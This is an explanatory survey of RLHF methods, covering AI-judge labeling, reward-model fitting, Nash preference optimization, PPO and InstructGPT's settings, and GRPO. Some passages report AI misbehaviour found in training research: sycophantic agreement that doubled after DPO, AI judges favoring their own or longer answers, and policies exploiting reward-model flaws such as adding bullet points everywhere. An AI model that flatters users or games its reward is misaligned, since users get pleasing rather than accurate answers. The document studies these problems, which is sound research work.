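A reward model can be fitted to an AI judge's choices just as it can to a person's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that an AI model does. It reports that AI feedback can match human feedback for summarization and dialogue at much lower cost, but that the judge's biases carry over into training.

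Two public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 as the judge. Wang and colleagues objected that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of such labels, and that GPT-4 favors its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. Newer judges are much more capable, so the first objection has weakened. However, *Aligning to Illusions* found that AI judges still relied on superficial cues, and warns against treating them as a simple replacement for people.

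Some developers use a small amount of human data to guide large-scale AI labeling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, the AI judges received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labeled examples from a trusted set. Other developers label part of their data by a rule instead of a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers combined GPT-judged pairs with pairs in which the response from a 32-billion-parameter model counts as preferred and the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model counts as rejected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 from longer conversations.

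The rule works because DPO learns from the contrast between two responses. When Olmo's developers used better models to generate all the responses, the results were no better than with their older dataset. Results improved when they widened the gap between the preferred and rejected responses.

But responses from two models differ in more than quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement offered to please the user, more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the pairs labeled by model size produced more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs, so the increase did not require annotators to reward flattery.

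AI judges introduce a different bias, towards length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote responses about 200 characters longer on average than one trained on pairs labeled by model size. Human labels have similar problems. Lambert lists sycophancy and a preference for long or heavily formatted answers among the known biases in preference data.

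### Responses from the model being trained

Preference data is on-policy when the compared responses come from the model being trained and off-policy when they come from other models. Developers often use "on-policy" loosely to include responses from an earlier version of the same model, and InstructGPT's data was mostly on-policy in this looser sense. Preference data can be both on-policy and offline if the developer collects all the comparisons from the SFT model before policy training begins, but the policy's outputs become less like those responses as it trains.

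According to Lambert, developers work on the assumption that on-policy data is best, because models tend to respond differently and comparisons are most useful when they cover responses the model would actually give. He adds that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. Developers also use off-policy data. HelpSteer3-Preference contains responses from 17 models, and *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with DPO on off-policy human rankings.

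In direct comparisons, whether on-policy or off-policy data worked better depended on the model and the task. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), on-policy data consistently produced better results for Llama-3 but slightly worse ones for Phi-2, a smaller model, particularly when training started from the SFT model. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs off-policy responses to introduce the preferred behaviour, and benefits from comparisons of its own responses only later. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy data helped more with mathematics and coding, and off-policy data helped more with creative writing and personal recommendations. A mixture of both did better than either alone with the same total number of responses.

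## How the reward model is fitted to comparisons

Fitting a reward model to people's choices requires an assumption about how those choices depend on the quality of the responses they compare. The usual assumption comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) still treat it as the standard formulation in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models.

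### From choices to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, y). If p is the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l, the log-odds of that choice equal the difference in reward:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l).

Solving for p gives

p = σ(r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ converts any difference in reward into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and a larger difference makes the choice more predictable.

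Since nobody can observe r*, developers train a network, r̂, to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, this means minimizing the same kind of loss as in supervised fine-tuning, a sum of negative log-probabilities:

L(r̂) = −Σ ln σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), summed over all pairs in D.

If the reward model gives one explanation of the moon landing a score of 2 and another a 1, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first is 0.731. The pair adds −ln 0.731, or 0.313, to the loss if the labeler prefers the first, and −ln 0.269, or 1.313, if the labeler prefers the second.

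| Reward gap | Predicted probability | Loss if the labeler agrees | Loss if the labeler disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |

The two losses always differ by exactly the reward gap, so confident mistakes produce large losses. They also influence training the most, because each pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, this factor is 0.269 if the labeler agrees with the model and 0.731 if not.

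The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. If 73.1% of labelers prefer the first explanation, a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.582. A gap of 0 gives 0.693 and a gap of 3 gives 0.855, so an overconfident model does worse than one that predicts 50%. But most InstructGPT comparisons had only one label, and the loss on a single labeled pair keeps falling toward zero as the gap in favor of the chosen response grows. The network can learn moderate gaps only because labelers chose differently on similar pairs.

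### The zero point and the scale

Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between those rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1. The added number can also vary from prompt to prompt, so the comparisons can't show whether a poem with a reward of 3 is better than a translation with a reward of 1, since no labeler compared the two.

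Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to the reward model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score then meant that a response scored above the average demonstration. Because the constant was the same for every prompt, it did not make scores comparable between prompts.

The comparison data constrains the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the higher-reward response from 0.731 to 0.881. This new prediction may not match the labelers' choices.

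### The network and its training

The InstructGPT reward model is a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. In an ordinary language model, the last layer converts the network's internal representation of the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with a layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The network takes the prompt and the response together as input.

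The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets, most of them for question answering. This choice was made mostly for historical reasons, and starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results.

The researchers used this one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. This made it less suitable for initializing PPO's value function, a network that predicts how much reward to expect. Using a reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led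 to equally strong policies.

In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network trained on each response up to eight times per pass and overfit after a single pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. Each response then contributes to only one update per pass, and the network processes it once instead of once for every pair that contains it. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

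Even with this change, a second epoch clearly worsened predictions on held-out data, so the researchers stopped after one. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. One epoch became standard practice but is no longer a firm rule. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on newer datasets of separate pairs, and eight of the best eighteen were trained for two epochs.

### Accuracy and labeler agreement

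Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% by those in the group left out.

A reward model could score above 72.4%, even though labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A perfect reward model, one that always picked the better response, would disagree with a labeler only when the labeler was wrong, while two labelers disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If each labeler is right about 84% of the time, as the earlier estimate from this agreement rate suggests, a perfect reward model would score about 84%.

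By the same arithmetic, an accuracy of 72.4% means that the reward model picked the correct answer about 83% of the time, and 69.6% means about 79%. It was roughly as reliable as one labeler, and somewhat less reliable for labelers whose choices it had not been trained on. These estimates are probably too high, because a model trained on people's choices is likely to share some of their mistakes, such as favoring a confident wrong answer. All five groups of labelers worked for OpenAI under the same instructions, so the drop of about three percentage points in accuracy is weak evidence about how well the model would predict the general public's choices.

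### Fitting the full ranking

InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses at once, and splitting a ranking into pairs discards the information that the pairs came from one ordering. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response with reward r is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all responses not yet ranked.

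If three responses, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking A first is e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.665. The probability of then picking B over C is 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.486. The pairwise method instead multiplies the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, which gives 0.471. It treats the three comparisons as independent, which assigns about 13% of the probability to cycles that no ranking can produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

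This mistake does not bias the result in the long run. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that both methods converge to the true reward if people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. The pairwise method works because each pair on its own still follows Bradley-Terry. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rankings, so halving either one takes four times as much data.

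Fitting the full ranking is asymptotically more efficient: with enough data, its estimates vary less around the true value. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking method also had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four. Their theory doesn't establish the same advantage for small datasets. The error bound they proved for the full-ranking method is the worse of the two, since it grows with the square of the number of responses, but they think this is because their proof is loose.

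The analysis assumes the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if developers trained only the last layer of the network, but InstructGPT's developers trained all of it. The proof also measures error only in the directions in which the compared responses' features differ, so a small error does not guarantee a policy trained on the reward will be good.

The efficiency gain also depends on people ranking in the way Plackett-Luce describes. A labeler who chooses the best of nine responses carefully but orders the rest carelessly violates the model's assumptions. Zhu and colleagues cite research recommending that people compare no more than seven options at once, and InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine. Pairs are more convenient when labelers declare ties, because developers can drop the tied pairs.

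### Cycles and disagreement

Bradley-Terry places every response on a single scale, which is a strong restriction. If A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with the same probability, the two reward gaps add up, so A must beat C with probability 0.881. Cyclic preferences are impossible because a response can't have both a higher and a lower reward than another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the decisive disadvantage of modeling comparisons through scores.

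A group can have cyclic preferences even when every member is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank a short, a vivid and a detailed explanation of the moon landing. The first prefers short, then vivid, then detailed; the second prefers vivid, then detailed, then short; and the third prefers detailed, then short, then vivid. Two of the three prefer short to vivid, two prefer vivid to detailed, and two prefer detailed to short. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all these comparisons with equal weight gives the three explanations the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the labelers split two to one.

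*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates how common such cycles are. Three responses can be ranked in six orders, and about 6% of random mixtures of those orders produce a majority cycle. With at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, under certain assumptions about how the labelers' rankings vary. Cycles are less of a problem than these results suggest, because real labelers share many preferences, such as a dislike of factual errors, and a cycle among mediocre responses matters little if everyone agrees on the best one. We can't tell from InstructGPT's dataset how often cycles occur in practice, because most of its comparisons had a single label, and one person's ranking never contains a cycle.

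Disagreement also causes problems when preferences don't form cycles. Suppose 60% of people prefer a formal reply and 40% a casual one. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a reward gap of about 0.41 whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two groups hold firm and opposite views. Always giving the formal reply matters little to users in the first case, but in the second it leaves 40% of them with a reply they clearly dislike.

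The policy with the highest average reward doesn't always win the most comparisons, even when Bradley-Terry describes people's choices perfectly, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues. Suppose one policy always writes responses with a reward of 1, while another writes a response with a reward of 10 one time in five and a reward of 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average reward, but people prefer the first policy's response about 58% of the time.

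### Preference models and Nash equilibrium

A model can instead predict choices without scoring individual responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines a preference model as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′ for a given prompt. The network takes both responses as input, and the only requirement is that the probabilities for y over y′ and for y′ over y sum to one. Such a model can represent the cycle among the three explanations exactly.

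With no score to maximize, training needs a different goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and later work treat alignment as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player wins when people prefer its policy's response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy at equilibrium, and no other policy wins against it more than half the time.

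In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each explanation a third of the time. If the reference policy writes the short explanation 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, a Bradley-Terry reward model that scores all three equally provides no training signal to change these frequencies. Yet people would prefer the detailed explanation to a response sampled from this policy about 64% of the time.

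Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a reward. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that with a standard algorithm the policy circles the equilibrium without converging to it. Only the average of all the policies along the way converges, so a developer would have to store many copies of the model. A KL penalty towards a reference policy makes the latest policy converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game, which can differ from what people prefer. The researchers therefore solve the penalized game, make the result the new reference policy, and repeat. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium of the original game.

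Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, found another difficulty, which is that common iterative methods learn only from responses the current policy already tends to write. They constructed a problem in which the number of comparisons these methods need grows exponentially with 1/β, so a weak KL penalty can make learning extremely slow. They avoided this by also sampling from a second policy, trained to find responses that expose gaps in what the first has learned. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version of this method beat the reward-based and Nash methods they tested. But the method needs new preferences throughout training, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was trained offline.

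Nash methods handle cyclic preferences better than disagreement between groups. If there are only two options and 60% of people prefer the formal reply, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is always to give the formal reply. A preference model that averages over annotators still has no information about which kind of user is asking. Helping the minority requires a different objective, such as that of MaxMin-RLHF. Nan and colleagues describe this method as learning separate rewards for subgroups and training the policy towards the group it currently serves worst.

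### What makes a reward model useful

Most developers still use a single score, and they usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks responses correctly. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model will train a policy.

Malik and colleagues tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three incorrect ones. They then used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses from a language model. Scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, but they predicted PPO results much less well. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks, and a comparable model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. PPO roughly matched the DPO model with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, so a more accurate reward model barely helped beyond a moderate level.

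The relationship between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, even if it had a top benchmark score, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model. InstructGPT's policies and reward model were all in the same family, since they descended from GPT-3.

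In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Reinforcement learning makes responses more probable when they score above the policy's average. If the responses the policy is likely to write all have nearly the same score, training changes the policy slowly. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three responses just as accurately as 0, 0.5 and 1, but give a much weaker training signal. The researchers measured this spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses, and proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

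The experiment tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward, in place of human preferences. Five new reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth was built by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows two of the five trained models, the compressed version, and the true reward, all normalized to the same scale.

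| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models did better than training directly on the true reward. This advantage is temporary, because with longer training, gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and can reverse as the policy exploits its errors. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations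 come from only a few reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so the exact values mean little.

The theory also helps explain why Malik and colleagues' benchmark predicted best-of-16 selection better than it predicted PPO performance. Choosing the best of 16 responses depends only on how the reward model ranks them, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task. Because reward variance depends on the policy's own responses, a reward model can suit one policy but not another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with public reward models, none of which was best for every policy they trained.

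Predicting a reward model's usefulness is even harder when preferences differ between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences and compares the resulting rankings with how well each model trains a policy using PPO. The rank correlation was 0.37, which is low but higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternative benchmarks.

Some developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, in *R-Align*. The two predicted human preferences about equally well on the HelpSteer3 data, at 74.7% and 74.1%. The researchers then trained the same initial policy with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained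 with RRM-32B collapsed.

The researchers attribute this to correct choices made for bad reasons. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but the reasoning it generates cites the reply's bullet points. A policy can exploit this preference by adding bullet points to everything. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to get both the choice and the reasoning right, and its figure was 29.2%, compared with 46.9% for a version trained on choices alone.

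Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also judged whether the reasoning matched them, so these figures partly measure similarity to Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the lowest rate of mismatched reasoning on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%. A model's written explanation also may not reveal what determined its choice. But the contrast between the two training runs doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement, and it shows that two reward models with almost the same accuracy can lead to very different policies.

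## How the policy is trained against the reward model

The last step of the pipeline trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This step needs no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues started from a supervised model and trained it against the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

### The objective and its exact solution

The policy π should maximize

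J(π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over training prompts x and over responses y sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is also an average over prompts. The weight β acts as a price. At β = 0.02, one nat of divergence costs as much as 0.02 points of reward.

This objective comes from control theory of the 2000s, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and Ziegler and colleagues later adopted it for fine-tuning language models. If β is 0, the reference policy drops out of the objective, and nothing in the objective discourages the model from losing its earlier abilities.

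The objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt, and suppose the probability of each response can take any value as long as all of them sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) is zero:

r̂(x, y) − β(ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

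Solving for ln π(y|x) gives ln π_ref(y|x) + r̂(x, y)/β + c, where c is the same for every response to the prompt. Taking the exponential of both sides gives the optimal policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the moon-landing prompt has three possible responses.

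| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of further requests | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Vague explanation | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clear explanation | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At β = 1, the three factors exp(r̂/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing these products by their sum, 1.98, gives the optimal policy's probabilities. At β = 0.5, the factors are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, so the clear explanation gets most of the probability.

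The optimal policy balances reward against the penalty for departing from the reference policy. At β = 1, the reference policy has an average reward of 0.4 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.40. A policy that always wrote the clear explanation would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, so its objective would be −0.30. The optimal policy has an objective of 0.68.

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because the constant cancels when Z(x) rescales the probabilities, so it doesn't matter that human comparisons leave that constant undetermined. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β means little unless the reward model's scale is also known.

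Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring response with odds of 2.72 to 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds between the two responses by the same 2.72. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it multiplies them by 2.72 to the 50th power, or about 5 × 10²¹. The optimal policy at that setting is therefore very far from the reference policy, and InstructGPT's fairly short training presumably stopped well before reaching it.

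Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on training after pretraining, rewrites the objective as a single divergence. For each prompt,

J(π) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing J means minimizing the divergence from π*. Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a KL divergence, but with the two distributions in the opposite order, so it averages over the demonstrations instead of the policy's own responses. Its loss becomes very large if the model gives any demonstration a tiny probability, so the model must cover all of them. Reinforcement learning scores only the responses the policy generates, so the policy can concentrate on some good responses and rarely produce others.

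Developers can't compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. RLHF approaches the optimum by sampling, while direct preference optimization rearranges the same formula to avoid the reward model.

### Learning from sampled responses

The reward model scores a finished text, and the policy produced that text by picking tokens at random. Ordinary training would need to follow a small change in the parameters through to the score, but a random choice of token breaks that chain. Policy-gradient methods get around this with an identity from calculus, ∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) · ∇ln π(y|x), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. If R(y) is a response's reward, then

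∇ Σ π(y|x) · R(y) = Σ π(y|x) · R(y) · ∇ln π(y|x).

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so it can be estimated from a batch of samples. Each update raises the log-probability of every sampled response in proportion to its reward.

This estimate is noisy. If all rewards lie between 5 and 6, the update strongly reinforces every sampled response, which makes the small differences in reward hard to detect. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces the noise. As Lambert explains, the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged because the probabilities sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, and a response with a negative advantage becomes less probable. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update.

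### One round of PPO

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which involves four networks. The sizes below are for the largest InstructGPT model.

| Network | Parameters | Trained in this step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion | Yes | Generates responses |
| Reference policy | 175 billion | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | 6 billion | No | Scores each complete response |
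| Value network | 6 billion | Yes | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, and the value network starts from the reward model's parameters.

A round begins with the policy writing a batch of responses to randomly chosen prompts. The reward model then gives each complete response one score. The reference policy reads the same responses and computes the probability it would have given each token. For the token at position t, the penalty is

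β · (ln π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − ln π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)).

The per-token penalties for a response sum to β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the average of this sum over the policy's responses is β times the KL divergence. A single token receives a bonus instead of a penalty if the reference policy assigns it a higher probability than the policy does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every token receives its own penalty and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

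PPO next estimates how much each token contributed, treating tokens as separate steps even though the objective treats the response as one action. Suppose the policy generates "People reached space" and the reward model scores it 1.20. The policy gave "reached" a probability of 0.4, the reference policy gave it 0.2, and their probabilities for the other tokens matched. With β = 0.02, the penalty on "reached" is 0.02 · ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.014.

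| Token | Reward after penalty | Value prediction before the token | One-step advantage | Full-return advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.386 |
| reached | −0.014 | 0.80 | 0.286 | 0.386 |
| space | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The one-step advantage is the token's reward plus the change in the value network's prediction. It credits "reached", after which the prediction rose from 0.80 to 1.10, but its accuracy depends on those predictions. The full-return advantage adds up all the rewards from that token onwards and subtracts the prediction made before it. It uses the actual score, but it also gives "People" credit for what came later.

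PPO normally blends the two with generalized advantage estimation. A token's blended advantage is its one-step advantage, plus λ times the next token's, plus λ² times the one after that, and so on. λ = 0 gives the one-step column and λ = 1 gives the full-return column. The value network trains alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

Finally, PPO updates the policy. Generating responses is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch, but after the first one the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximizes

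min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases in the probability of "reached" once it has gone from 0.4 to 0.48. If the token had a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability would end at 0.32.

Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets the objective correct an update that goes the wrong way. If the probability of "reached" falls to 0.3 despite its positive advantage, the unclipped term applies and later updates push it back up. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but updates for other tokens can still move it there.

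*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested this design on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on updates, the average score was −0.39, because the policy ended up far worse on one task than when it started. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. Penalizing divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping scored at most 0.74. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, but OpenAI also used ε = 0.2 for a model with 175 billion parameters.

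Clipping compares the policy with its own version from the start of the round, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. A token that becomes 1.2 times as probable in every round is 95 times as probable after 25 rounds. Only the KL penalty measures the policy's total distance from the reference policy.

### InstructGPT's settings

Ouyang and colleagues chose β = 0.02 after testing a range of values. Human ratings of the resulting models were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues had instead adjusted β during training. As Lambert describes it, they set a target divergence, raised β when the policy exceeded it and lowered β when the policy fell short, changing β by at most 2% per step. Runs with different random seeds ended at a similar divergence, which made them easier to compare. Developers have since gone back to a small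 fixed β, or dropped the penalty.

Training ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt, one response and one reward. There were about 31,000 prompts, so each came up roughly eight times. This is less repetitive than eight epochs of supervised training, because the policy writes a new response each time. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer didn't help.

With 512 episodes per batch, training takes 500 rounds. The researchers tried batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 on the smallest model, and people rated the results of 512 highest. They split each batch into eight minibatches of 64 and made one update per minibatch, or about 4,000 updates overall. Minibatches of 32 worked slightly better, but minibatches of 64 used the GPUs more efficiently.

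The clip ratio ε was 0.2. Clipping probably mattered less here than in robotics, where Schulman and colleagues went through each batch several times. InstructGPT's training used each response only once. The probability ratio ρ is also exactly 1 on the first of the eight minibatches in each round, so clipping could affect only the other seven.

The researchers also applied no discount, so a reward at the end of a long response counted as much as one at the end of a short response. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, so the responses came from the same distribution that the objective averages over. Without the pretraining term described below, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

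### The pretraining term

PPO training lowered the models' scores on some public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective. They called this variant PPO-ptx, and it produced the models that they named InstructGPT. The full objective is

J_ptx(π) = E[r̂(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + γ · E[ln π(z)],

where the first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's responses y, and the second is over texts z from GPT-3's pretraining data. The last term is the ordinary pretraining objective. Plain PPO sets γ to 0, and PPO-ptx sets it to 27.8.

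The value of γ isn't comparable to the β of 0.02, because γ multiplies the log-probability of internet text and β multiplies a divergence between two policies. The researchers found that a γ of at least 20 was enough to recover the lost performance on the smallest model. Higher values lowered the reward but barely changed human ratings. They chose 27.8 because it worked for all three model sizes.

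For every minibatch, the researchers computed the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, multiplied the second by γ, and added the two before updating the policy. They used eight pretraining examples for every episode, or about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With only four per episode, the loss on pretraining data often rose during training. Using 32 per episode led to better human ratings in early tests but took several times as long.

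The pretraining term works because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Changes that help with a customer's request can therefore damage unrelated abilities, and training on pretraining text counteracts this. If the model could set the probabilities for each prompt independently, as the exact solution assumes, training on web pages would not affect its answers to prompts that don't appear in those pages. A stronger KL penalty is a poor substitute because it applies only to responses to the training prompts. The researchers raised β a hundredfold, and this did not fully restore the benchmark scores.

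### Dropping the value network

The value network is the least convenient part of PPO because it takes up memory and has to train alongside the policy. According to Lambert, researchers also have no established best practice for building one from a language model. Many newer systems do without one and estimate the baseline by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing their rewards.

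The simplest version is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), in which the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose four attempts at a math problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, is the best-known of these methods. For a group of G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

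A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

In the same example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for the others. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't give a good step in a proof more credit than the other steps, which a value network might do. The original version of GRPO kept a KL penalty towards a reference policy such as the SFT model, as *Target Policy Optimization* notes, but applied it directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

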